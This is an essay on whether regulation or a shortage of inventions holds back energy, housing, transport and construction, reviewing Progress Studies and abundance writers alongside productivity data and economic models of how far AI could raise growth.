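# Is regulation what holds back energy, housing and construction? Progress Studies and abundance writers on the limits of AI

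## The productivity slowdown and the 2019 call for Progress Studies

Progress Studies, named in 2019, is a loose movement of economists, entrepreneurs and essayists who want to find out why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. The abundance agenda is a related political programme that aims to make it easier to build and invent the things people lack. Writers in both ask why software has improved very quickly over the last half-century while homes, power lines and railways have not. The cause could be a lack of technology, or rules that stop people from building with the technology they already have. The answer affects how much artificial intelligence (AI) could help. AI that can invent could revive the physical economy if a shortage of inventions is holding it back, but if the obstacle is regulation, AI might produce excellent designs that nobody is allowed to build.

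### Measuring the slowdown

The usual evidence for a slowdown is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), calculates TFP by dividing an index of output by an index of combined inputs. In 2025 the output of private businesses outside farming rose 2.6% and their combined inputs rose 1.7%, so TFP grew 0.8% (the figures are rounded).

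TFP is a residual, though people often read it as a measure of technology. The Bureau lists efficiency, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses among the things that affect it. Suppose a builder needs twice as many staff hours to get the same apartment block approved. Output stays the same, inputs rise and measured TFP falls, just as it would if the builder had lost some of its technical knowledge. So a low TFP figure alone is not enough to tell a lack of inventions from obstructive rules.

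There is little doubt that TFP growth fell around 1973. A table in *The Decline in Productivity Growth*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston volume, gives rates for the US business economy back to 1800. Taub (1985), in *The outlook for productivity growth*, covers the years before and after the slowdown, and Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, extends the record to mid-2026.

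| Years | US TFP growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | 2.2% | *The Decline in Productivity Growth* |
| 1948–1973 | 2.4% | *The Decline in Productivity Growth* |
| 1966–1973 | 1.7% | Taub |
| 1973–1981 | 0.2% | Taub |
| 1996–2004 | 2.0% | Li |
| 2005–2022 | 0.5% | Li |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 0.7% | Li |

A popular estimate, given in Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, is that people would be twice as rich today if the old growth rates had continued. Fifty years of growth at 2.4% multiplies productivity by about 3.3, while fifty years at 0.9%, the Bureau's average for 1987 to 2025, multiplies it by about 1.6. But the 2.4% series subtracts only tangible inputs, so it counts the gains from a better-educated workforce as productivity growth, whereas the Bureau removes them. The economist Edward Denison, who also removed them, found growth of 1.66% a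 year before 1973 and 0.08% from 1973 to 1982, according to Reed College's *Information Technology and Productivity*. With Denison's pre-1973 rate in place of 2.4%, the same calculation implies that people would be about 45% richer, which is still a very large difference, before counting any investment that faster productivity growth would have attracted.

It is harder to tell whether the slow period has ended. Labour productivity, or output per hour, has grown at 2.5% a year since the start of 2023. Li attributes 1.3 points of that to capital investment and to firms using their workers and machines more intensively, and roughly another half point to changes in the skills and experience of the workforce. The rest is the modest TFP growth in the table. Of the four sectors that have adopted AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed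 more to growth than it did before the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses a statistical model to sort the past into fast and slow periods. At the end of 2025, the model put the probability of a fast period at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. Its results were also inconclusive when the data stopped at 1997, although the computer boom had already begun by then.

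### Atoms, bits and the Great Stagnation

Progress writers describe uneven growth as a contrast between "bits", meaning software and information, and "atoms", meaning the physical economy of energy, housing and transport. Industry data partly support this contrast. According to a Cato Institute analysis, the industries that produce information technology made up 2.5% of postwar output but account for most of the TFP growth since the 1970s. But Fernald (2014) found that the slowdown that began a few years before the 2008 recession was especially pronounced in industries that make information technology or use it heavily.

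Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, named the period in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had reached a technological plateau after using up its "low-hanging fruit", meaning gains that a country can collect only once. In a January 2023 interview with Jon Baskin of *The Point*, Cowen based his case on productivity and median wages, both of which slowed around 1973, and said "we're still not sure why." The book's remedies, as Baskin recalled them, included funding science and raising the status of scientists. They did not discuss permits, though Cowen remarked in passing that deregulating land would make cabins cheaper.

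Cowen also told Baskin that the stagnation was over, citing mRNA vaccines, large language models and green energy. TFP figures do not yet show this. But three years of modest figures are weak evidence against him because, as he added, computers and electricity both took decades to change everyday life.

### What Collison and Cowen asked for

In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field of research on progress in *We Need a New Science of Progress*, an article for *The Atlantic* (Collison and Cowen, 2019). They defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the last two centuries or so. Small differences in the rate of progress compound. They calculated that children reach adulthood 35% better off than their parents at 1% a year, and about two and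 a half times as well off at 3%.

Most of Collison and Cowen's examples are institutions and places. In 1861 William Barton Rogers published the plan for what became the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and over the following decades a group of reformers who admired the German universities founded or rebuilt many of America's best ones. Collison and Cowen call this "progress engineering" and ask whether people could do it again on purpose. They note that discovery has clustered in small areas, such as Renaissance Florence, northern England at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and today Silicon Valley and the life-science firms of Basel. They also ask why Silicon Valley arose in California rather than in Japan or Boston. They think scholars have partial answers to questions like this, but that these answers are scattered. The example in an excerpt that Cowen posted in Marginal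 Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* is how to find and train gifted students, which psychometricians, sociologists, economists and education researchers all study without necessarily attending the same conferences.

They also wanted the field to be practical. In *Where is "Progress Studies" Going?*, Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy, singled out as key their line that Progress Studies is "closer to medicine than biology", because it aims to treat as well as to understand. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer who runs the non-profit Roots of Progress, replied that the comparison covers only one kind of advocacy. He recalled their article's example of teaching companies better management, which resembles medicine because it applies what researchers have learned. But nobody argues in favor of sickness, he said, so medicine has no counterpart to persuading people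 that progress is desirable at all.

Collison and Cowen hardly blamed regulation in their 2019 article. Their research questions concern training young talent, the workings of small groups, incentives for scientists and entrepreneurs, differences in productivity between organisations, and the selection and funding of scientists. They list "policies" among the things worth studying, but not zoning, permits or environmental review. If they suspected any one cause, it was the way societies organise research. The claim that permission to build is the main obstacle belongs to later works, including a 2023 essay by the economist Eli Dourado and the book *Abundance* (2025) by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Dourado's work is still connected to the 2019 article, since Collison's list of responses to it includes one of his.

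### The quarrel over novelty

The article annoyed many academics. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, described the dispute for Project Syndicate. Critics pointed out that many economists already study why technology clusters form, why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did and why some firms are so much more productive than others. Gina Neff of Oxford observed that the Industrial Revolution had given rise to sociology, which Neff called "Progress Studies 1.0". *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*, a ruder review in Lady Science, asked whether the article was a manifesto, an outline or a dream journal.

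Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution that the article discusses its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs, which rebuts the charge of ignorance. The more interesting disagreement is over whether the existing work achieves much when taken together. Coyle sided with Collison and Cowen on this, arguing that universities reward researchers for specialising ever more narrowly, so some large questions are neglected. Her example was automation, where nobody has properly explained why the first Industrial Revolution hurt the typical worker while mass production in the mid-twentieth century brought high employment and widely shared prosperity.

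The Conversation's *Can progress studies contribute to knowledge?* raises a separate objection that has held up better. It asks what the progress is towards, who the success is for, and at what cost. Coyle similarly asked how to measure progress and who gets to experience it. These questions bear directly on the later argument about permits. A public hearing slows a project down, but it is also one of the few chances for people who will live beside it to object. Anyone who counts the delay as pure loss is already assuming an answer about whose success matters.

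### How Crawford came to accept the stagnation

Crawford connects the open question of 2019 to regulation. At first he did not believe in the stagnation, and he explained why he changed his mind in an essay called "Technological stagnation: why I came around". In an interview with Sean Speer of *The Hub*, he said that studying the history of inventions had convinced him, and he presented the case for stagnation as a count.

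Between 1870 and 1920, by Crawford's reckoning, five revolutions took place:

- electric power, with its lights, motors and generators
- the internal combustion engine, and with it cars, aeroplanes and the oil industry
- the telephone and radio
- applied chemistry, which produced synthetic fertiliser and the first plastics
- public health based on the germ theory of disease

Crawford finds only one or two major technological advances between 1970 and 2020. Computing and the internet are certainly one, and genetics might be another. Manufacturing, construction, transport and energy improved only incrementally. In his account, progress is slower than it was a century ago but still faster than at any time before the Industrial Revolution.

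A count like this depends on how one sorts inventions (are the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet one revolution or three?), but however finely one divides up computing, the second list contains almost no advances in physical technology. Crawford also relies on the slowing growth of GDP and TFP.

Crawford offered Speer three causes, which he thinks work together. First, the burden of regulation has grown, partly for the sake of safety and partly, he believes, because the counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s wanted to slow material progress. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes US federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major actions. Citing Dourado, Crawford said that the huge amount of paperwork agencies now produce resulted from decades of lawsuits and practice, not from the text of the law. Second, research funding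 passes through a few central bureaucracies, which can lock a field into a mistaken idea. Crawford suspects that this happened in Alzheimer's research. Third, the wider culture has lost its enthusiasm for an ambitious future. Easier permits would address only the first cause. Crawford did not estimate in the interview how much each cause contributes, so the interview gives no reason to treat regulation as the main one.

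### Rival explanations, and how to tell them apart

Rules vary from place to place more than technology does. If regulation is what holds building back, then places with the same machines, materials and engineers but different rules should build at noticeably different speeds and costs, and output should rise when a government relaxes a rule and changes nothing else. If a rival explanation is right, the results should be different.

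Perhaps ideas are getting harder to find, so that each improvement takes more research than the one before. Progress Studies arguably grew out of this view more than out of concern about permitting, since Collison describes the 2019 article as in some ways a sequel to an earlier one with Michael Nielsen, which argued that science was producing less for the money spent on it. One test is to look at fields where nobody needs a permit, such as software. If the research needed for a given gain has risen as steeply there as in nuclear power, then permits are not the reason. The view that ideas are getting harder to find is also the most hopeful diagnosis for AI, which could supply the extra research directly.

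Or perhaps the easy gains have run out, as Cowen argued in 2011. For example, a country can electrify only once. If he is right, construction and transport should have stalled even where approvals come quickly. A permissive country that kept finding much cheaper ways to build would be strong evidence against this view. Fernald similarly reads the slowdown of the 2000s as a return to normal after a decade of unusual gains from information technology.

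Others suspect that growth has been faster than the statistics show, because GDP misses the value of free online services. Cowen told Baskin that when the Chicago economist Chad Syverson tried to add up the unpriced benefits of the internet, they closed at most a third of the gap left by the slowdown. Physical measures such as homes completed, miles of power line and journey times offer another check, because they do not depend on price indexes. Crawford often cites American energy use per person, which has stagnated for fifty years, but more efficient appliances and the departure of heavy industry could explain that even if regulation had no effect.

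The oil crises are another possible explanation for the 1970s slowdown. William Nordhaus, in *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown*, found the damage concentrated in the most energy-intensive industries, which the crises hit hardest. The effects of oil prices are hard to separate from those of regulation, because many new environmental rules arrived in the same decade, according to The National Interest's *What We Can Learn From America's 1970s and 2000s Economic Slowdowns*, and power plants and heavy industry were obvious targets for them. Oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s, but productivity growth stayed low for another decade, which suggests a more lasting cause than the price of oil. Timing also complicates the regulatory explanation, since Taub has TFP growth dropping from 2.6% a year in 1948–66 to 1.7% in 1966–73, and NEPA took effect only in 1970. Other rich countries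 slowed down as well, which an American statute cannot explain, so a purely regulatory account needs those countries to have tightened their own rules at about the same time.

*Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2024) surveys possible explanations for the slowdown after 2005 in five advanced economies. In an earlier version, Lafond, Goldin and colleagues (2022) estimated that labour productivity growth fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points and concluded that no single explanation accounts for the fall. The causes they quantify include mismeasurement, weaker investment per worker, slower trade growth and slower improvement in how well economies direct labour and capital to their best uses. Zoning could contribute to the last of these by keeping workers out of expensive cities, but it would be one cause among several. The case against regulation therefore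 has to rest on particular industries, where one can see the permits, delays and costs directly.

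## Dourado and Crawford on what AI can and cannot unblock

In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Eli Dourado went through the economy industry by industry in *Heretical thoughts on AI* and asked whether AI might change "everything except the economy". His worry comes from the history of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics, and Dourado thinks this was still true after the internet and the smartphone. He cannot imagine working without Google and Slack, so he would expect productivity to have soared, but he trusts the statistics, which show that it did not.

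### Four industries and one exception

Dourado argues that land-use policy is the biggest driver of housing costs in large cities, and that computers do little to change local politics. He doubts that construction robots will help much and writes the industry off, though he invites readers to prove him wrong. He had once expected the internet to end estate agents' hold on home sales, but in 2023 they still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes.

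He is more hopeful about energy technology. Digital tools have already improved drilling and turbine design, and AI might find new materials and battery chemistries. But anyone who wants to build a wind farm, a pipeline or a transmission line still faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits, and he knows of no reason to think AI will solve these problems.

Nearly all his transport examples are political. The Biden administration opposed cutting the crew of a cargo train by even one person, supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years, and English-speaking countries pay unusually high prices for subways. In health, he thinks AI could contribute most by making drugs cheaper to develop, since a pill that replaces an operation saves the work of highly trained specialists. The obstacle is the cost of clinical trials.

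Media is the exception. Dourado is sure that AI will disrupt it, because publishing requires no environmental impact statement and the First Amendment keeps the industry open to all. But media is "perhaps 2 percent" of world GDP, and people may already have nearly all the content they can use. Dourado had two television channels as a child in Portugal, and he guesses that he now has a million times as much to watch and read. Another millionfold increase might not change his life at all.

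Dourado concludes that without political work on land use, energy, transport and trials, the Great Stagnation will continue however good AI becomes. He admits that he could be wrong. As a teenager he streamed a surfing clip over a dial-up modem at about one frame per second and decided that online video would never work. But he says he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would add nothing meaningful to economic growth.

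The argument has four premises:

1. Housing, energy, transport and health are a large part of the economy.
2. Rules and politics are their binding constraint, meaning the limit whose removal would raise output when removing other limits would not.
3. AI does not loosen rules.
4. Growth in the rest of the economy cannot make up for these industries.

Whether rules are the binding constraint, and whether AI can loosen them, depends on the industry. The next two sections cover the evidence on housing and energy. This section tests the claims about size and about growth elsewhere, which concern the whole economy.

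### How far one stalled sector can hold back the rest

As an illustration, imagine an economy with two sectors of equal size. AI transforms one of them, whose output is a, while rules freeze the other, whose output is b. Total output is

Y = 1/(0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Both sectors start at 1, so Y is 1. If AI raises a to 10 while b stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.82. However large a becomes, Y can't exceed 2, because the first term shrinks toward zero and leaves 1/0.5.

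This formula assumes that people cannot easily replace one sector's products with the other's. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. It is the percentage change in the ratio of quantities bought when the relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity in this formula is 1/2, and other values give very different results.

| Output of the AI sector (a) | Y, elasticity 1/2 | Y, elasticity 1 | Y, perfect substitutes |
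|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If the elasticity is 1 or more, enough growth in one sector can make up for any amount of stagnation in the other, so Dourado's fourth premise is false. If the elasticity is lower, there is a ceiling, because the AI sector's products become cheap as they become plentiful, and spending moves to whatever is still scarce. When a reaches 10, the AI sector's share of spending has fallen from a half to 9%, so further improvements affect only a small part of the economy.

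However, an economy can grow for years before it nears a ceiling. Suppose a grows tenfold over thirty years, or about 8% a year. Y then grows by 3.2% a year in the first decade, 1.9% in the second and 1.0% in the third. So even with half the economy frozen, AI could produce roughly two decades of respectable growth before stagnation returned. To conclude that stagnation will continue without a break, Dourado also needs the part of the economy that AI transforms to be small or slow to change, which is why his case depends so much on the 2% figure for media.

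The ceiling also depends on how much of the economy is frozen. At an elasticity of 1/2, it is one divided by the frozen share, so output could still grow up to fivefold if a fifth of the economy were frozen. Dourado calls his four industries "big ones" but does not add up their shares. Tyler Cowen puts the parts of the economy that resist change at roughly half, according to a summary of a January 2026 interview in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026). But his half consists of government, non-profits, higher education and health care, and only health care is also among Dourado's four industries.

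### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied the same problem, which he calls weak links. These are tasks that nothing else can easily replace, so the slowest of them limit total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

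Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, derive a general version of the ceiling. Suppose that AI supplies without limit everything that now accounts for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which must be below 1. (With s and σ both equal to 1/2, the factor is 2, as in the illustration.) Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of 1/2 infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer.

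That seems to support Dourado, but AI can change more than media and software. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work in every industry, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity raises GDP by about 18% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, raises it by 50% at 0.5, and more than triples it at 0.75. So Dourado was wrong to treat media as the only industry where AI could have a large effect, but his conclusion could still be roughly right if the elasticity is low.

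The elasticity that Dourado's argument depends on is hard to estimate. It measures how willing households are to accept more software, entertainment and advice in place of a bigger home or a shorter journey. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but for substitution between capital and labour. It seems reasonable to assume, without a measurement, that households are not very willing, since software cannot provide shelter.

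Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to further automation. In one simulation, machines improve at the pace seen across private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. These numbers depend on past rates of automation that the two economists estimated by asking ChatGPT, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers do in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

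These weak links differ from Dourado's. In the model, a weak link is a task that slowly improving people still perform, so a capable enough machine removes it. A town council's refusal to grant a permit is not a task, and a faster machine does not change it. The closest equivalent in the model is a task that nobody can ever automate. If such tasks make up 5% of the total and machines perform the other 95% without limit, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses Jones's work, connects more directly to Dourado's subject. It argues that AI will not create more land and that slow political change can itself be a weak link.

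### Will invention go where it is needed?

If one task were holding up the whole economy, firms would have an enormous incentive to aim their research at it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't capture this, because it has a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that investment can multiply, which would relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour.

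This is a good objection to the model, but it addresses only part of Dourado's case. High prices will attract inventors if building is slow because no machine can wire a house, but they have attracted builders for decades without removing neighbours' power to veto construction. Inventors can sometimes get round a veto by making the restricted thing unnecessary, as when a drug replaces surgery. But the substitute may be regulated too, as the drug is when it has to go through trials.

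More inventions might not be enough even where permits play no part. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues, who examined four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to and still turn ideas into growth about as well, and that something common to all firms is slowing growth. This supports Dourado's claim that ideas are not the main shortage, but it does not identify regulation as the cause. The cause could also be that ideas spread more slowly between firms or that the workforce is growing more slowly. Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline in business dynamism, but zoning is mostly local, so their result does not rule it out.

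Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Recent scenarios from the AI company Anthropic have growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, as Diane Coyle recounts in Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Coyle complains that such studies look at how much AI could produce but rarely consider what people would want it for, which is close to Dourado's remark about having enough to watch. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner.

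Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, fall in between. They are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, but they list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits. One is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, which won't hold if the things they want need scarce physical inputs. They think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. This forecast should trouble Dourado most, because Moll and Imas accept that bottlenecks matter and still expect growth fast enough to end the stagnation. The dispute is only partly about AI itself. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

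### Crawford's two kinds of problem

Jason Crawford shares most of Dourado's diagnosis but is far more optimistic about AI. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (2025), he separates problems that people do not yet know how to solve, such as curing cancer, from those that "we know how to solve, but prevent ourselves from solving". The first kind needs science and technology. In the manifesto's eleventh chapter, *A playbook for the next century of progress*, Crawford explains that housing belongs to the second kind and needs legal reform.

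Crawford blames regulators' incentives rather than regulators themselves. If an agency approves something that causes harm, the public blames it. If it blocks something useful, hardly anyone notices, and it gets no credit for approvals that turn out well. These incentives favour stricter rules, which are hard to remove once they exist. One of his examples is human insulin. A former official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, recalled that in the 1980s his boss delayed approving it despite compelling evidence, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

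Crawford's chapter on AI, *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, divides history into stone, agricultural and industrial ages. The world economy grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the first, a fraction of a percent in the second and single-digit percentages in the third. If the pattern continues, a fourth age would bring sustained double-digit growth, and Crawford considers AI the best candidate to drive it. AI would do for mental work what engines did for physical work. It would also make research cheaper, which would create new industries as well as improve old ones.

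He expects the change to be slow by the standards of AI forecasts. He takes four limits from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic: the need for data, the slowness of the physical world, the complexity of some problems, and social constraints. People also have to adapt AI to each use and reorganise their work around it. Steam engines appeared in the early 1700s, yet horses still did most ploughing in the early 1900s. He concludes that transforming most sectors "will probably take decades".

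Double-digit growth cannot last while housing, energy and transport stand still, unless people can readily substitute other things for them. Crawford's chapter is therefore compatible with Dourado's only if legal reform succeeds during the decades of rapid growth, or if new industries provide good substitutes for the blocked ones. Jones and Tonetti cannot settle whether new industries would do so, because their model has a fixed set of tasks and they leave new kinds of goods to later research. Crawford does not say how much of the fourth age would survive if reform failed, which is the case Dourado worries about.

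### Transport and health since 2023

Driverless cars are the clearest challenge to Dourado's pessimism about transport. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, gives more than half a million rides a week. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The AI improved, and regulators allowed the cars onto the streets. But on 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

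The ban arguably supports Dourado's case, since it shows that a state can still stop a technology that is safer on average. It also fits Crawford's account of regulators who respond to visible failures. But those failures were driving mistakes. Better AI could correct them, which would give California a reason to lift the ban, so capability and permission are not separate obstacles in this industry.

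Supersonic flight fits Dourado's argument better. A 1973 rule banned it over American land, whatever engineers could build. In 2025 an executive order directed the Federal Aviation Administration to replace the speed limit with a noise limit. This was the kind of political decision Dourado had called for, and AI did not bring it about. It also shows that a president can reverse Crawford's ratchet by overruling an agency, even if the agency has no incentive to loosen the rule itself.

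Health is the hardest of the four to classify. Dourado, citing the medical news site STAT, says trial costs rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and he blames most of the increase on "industry dysfunction", which is broader than regulation. Crawford says a new drug takes around 12 years and over $1 billion to reach the market. One of his sources is a paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, who coined the name "Eroom's Law" for the rising cost of drug development. They suggest four causes, only one of which is over-cautious regulation. Another part of the explanation is that researchers found the easier drugs first.

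AI could lower the cost of a successful drug without any change in the rules. Suppose each candidate costs $100 million to test and one in ten succeeds, so each approved drug costs $1 billion in trials. If AI chose better candidates and one in five succeeded, that figure would fall to $500 million, even if each trial cost the same. But AI could not shorten the years doctors must wait to see whether patients live longer. Dourado is right that trials are a bottleneck, but wrong if he means that AI has to fix the trials before it can help.

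### Have Dourado and Cowen changed their minds?

In May 2025 Dourado was still tracking total factor productivity, the measure he used in 2023, and it had fallen at an annual rate of 3.88% in the first quarter, according to Marginal Revolution's *You Can See the End of the Great Stagnation Everywhere* (2025). The post added that it was too early for AI to show up in the data, and one quarter's figure means little in any case.

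Later data don't settle the matter either. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, finds that the timing of the recent upturn in American labour productivity is evidence against AI being its only initial cause. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, reports on a Federal Reserve paper that attributes little if any of the upturn so far to AI. Dourado would have predicted this, but so would anyone who thinks firms need years to reorganise around a new technology.

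Cowen's forecast has barely changed since he first made it, although AI has improved enormously. In August 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, he guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. In early 2025, in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, he settled on half a point, still "very much a guess", and said he was not pessimistic about the models. He repeated the figure in the January 2026 interview. In a 2026 keynote, described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he said human bottlenecks would limit the increase in growth, which would rise from 2% to about 2.5%.

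Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive work also implies roughly half a percentage point of extra growth a year, if the 18% gain arrives over thirty years. That adds up slowly. By Cowen's arithmetic, an income of nearly $80,000 per person would grow in fifty years to almost $215,000 at 2% a year and almost $275,000 at 2.5%. Cowen believes that the Great Stagnation is over, and Dourado warned that it would continue, but half a point a year is so small that both could read the same decade of productivity figures as support for their view.

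## Abundance and the evidence from housing and construction

Dourado dismissed the idea that AI could help the housing industry. Klein and Thompson (2025) also start with housing in *Abundance*, the best-known political version of his complaint about building rules. They argue that America has largely chosen its scarcities. After the Second World War, the country built homes and roads very fast and polluted its air and rivers. Environmental laws then cleaned up much of the damage, but the same laws now slow the clean energy projects that environmentalists want.

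Klein and Thompson, both liberal journalists, also blame the Democrats' habit of subsidising demand. They gave people money for rent, college and health insurance, but paid less attention to supply. Suppose 120 households want 100 flats, and the government gives each household $200 a month towards rent. There are still only 100 flats, so rents rise and landlords collect much of the money. The median American home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and six times by 2020.

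Their evidence against local rules comes largely from comparing places. In 2022 Austin permitted 18 new homes per thousand residents, while Los Angeles and San Francisco struggled to permit three, according to the book's figures, repeated by Adler (2026) in *Book Review*.

The abundance programme combines removing rules with active government support. In an interview, *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (DiResta, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), Thompson praised Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme for Covid vaccines. The government backed several vaccine technologies at once, helped firms speed up their trials, arranged for glass vials that would survive extreme cold, then bought the doses and gave them away. The first vaccines were ready in about ten months, faster than any before them. Thompson wants officials to act as "bottleneck detectives" who find whatever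 is holding up a goal, whether a rule or a shortage of glass vials.

### What Klein and Thompson say about AI

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* opens with a scene set in 2050, in which AI, labour rights and economic reforms have reduced poverty and let most people finish a week's work in a few days without losing pay. In this scene, everyone shares the profits from AI because it draws on humanity's collective knowledge. According to a critical essay in Boston Review, Klein and Thompson also want the United States to take a leading role in directing AI's development.

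In the March 2025 interview, Frazier noted that Klein had written that artificial general intelligence could arrive within a year or so and that the country was not ready, and asked what was on Thompson's agenda. Thompson named faster approval for housing and fewer conditions on federal spending. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), Klein remarked that New York does not have a single significant AI company. He was arguing that talent clusters so strongly that restricting one rich city will not create another elsewhere.

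None of these statements amounts to Dourado's conclusion that stagnation will continue no matter how good AI becomes. Klein and Thompson treat AI as one source of abundance among several and leave its distribution to politics. Leyden complains in *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance* that most advocates of abundance give technology too little weight, and gives AI and robotics the leading role.

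### A car park in San Francisco

In 2022 developers proposed nearly 500 flats, many of them affordable, on a Nordstrom department store's car park near public transport in San Francisco. Before the developers could apply for approval, city planners had to do a preliminary review, which lists the studies, hearings and permits a project will need. According to 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted*, this review alone took over 500 days.

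In a hypothetical example, a developer who borrows $50 million for a site at 8% a year would pay about $5.6 million in interest over a 500-day wait, or $11,000 for each of 500 flats. That is a small part of the price of a San Francisco flat. Delay does more harm by adding risk, since interest rates may rise or a lawsuit may succeed before building starts, and some developers will not begin.

Klein told 99% Invisible that opponents of projects use delay as a deliberate tactic. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) makes public bodies study a project's effects, and opponents can sue if the study misses something. The law tests how thorough the study is, and a project gets little credit for being good for the environment. One man sued to stop the University of California, Berkeley, from expanding its dormitories, on the grounds that more students would bring rubbish and noise. Unions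 threaten CEQA suits to win concessions from developers, and defend the law because it gives them this leverage.

Some delays persist even though no group of residents wants them. Klein's example in Conversations with Tyler is a public toilet in a San Francisco park, which officials expected to cost $1.7 million although the site already had plumbing. At least seven agencies had a say, and nobody had set out to make it so expensive. Klein calls this "drift" and distinguishes it from rules that residents want. A mayor could presumably fix drift without opposition, but voters may punish a mayor who allows towers next to their houses.

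### Fifty years of falling productivity

Construction has become less productive by official measures. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. They calculate that if that figure had grown 1% a year instead of falling about 1%, output per worker in the whole economy would now be about 10% higher.

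The measured decline in construction productivity depends on the price index. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing spending by prices, and construction prices have risen 5.5% a year since 1970, compared with 3.4% for the economy as a whole. The decline disappears if the economy-wide index is used instead. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore counted houses. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 homes per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the years up to 2020. But the homes got bigger, and floor area per employee rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the wider economy. In housing at least, productivity seems to have stagnated rather than collapsed.

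They leave the cause open. A lack of investment does not explain the decline, since capital per worker rose slightly faster in construction than elsewhere. They also found that states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of the country's construction, which suggests that something stops productive builders from expanding. The problem extends beyond the United States. Construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries with comparable data.

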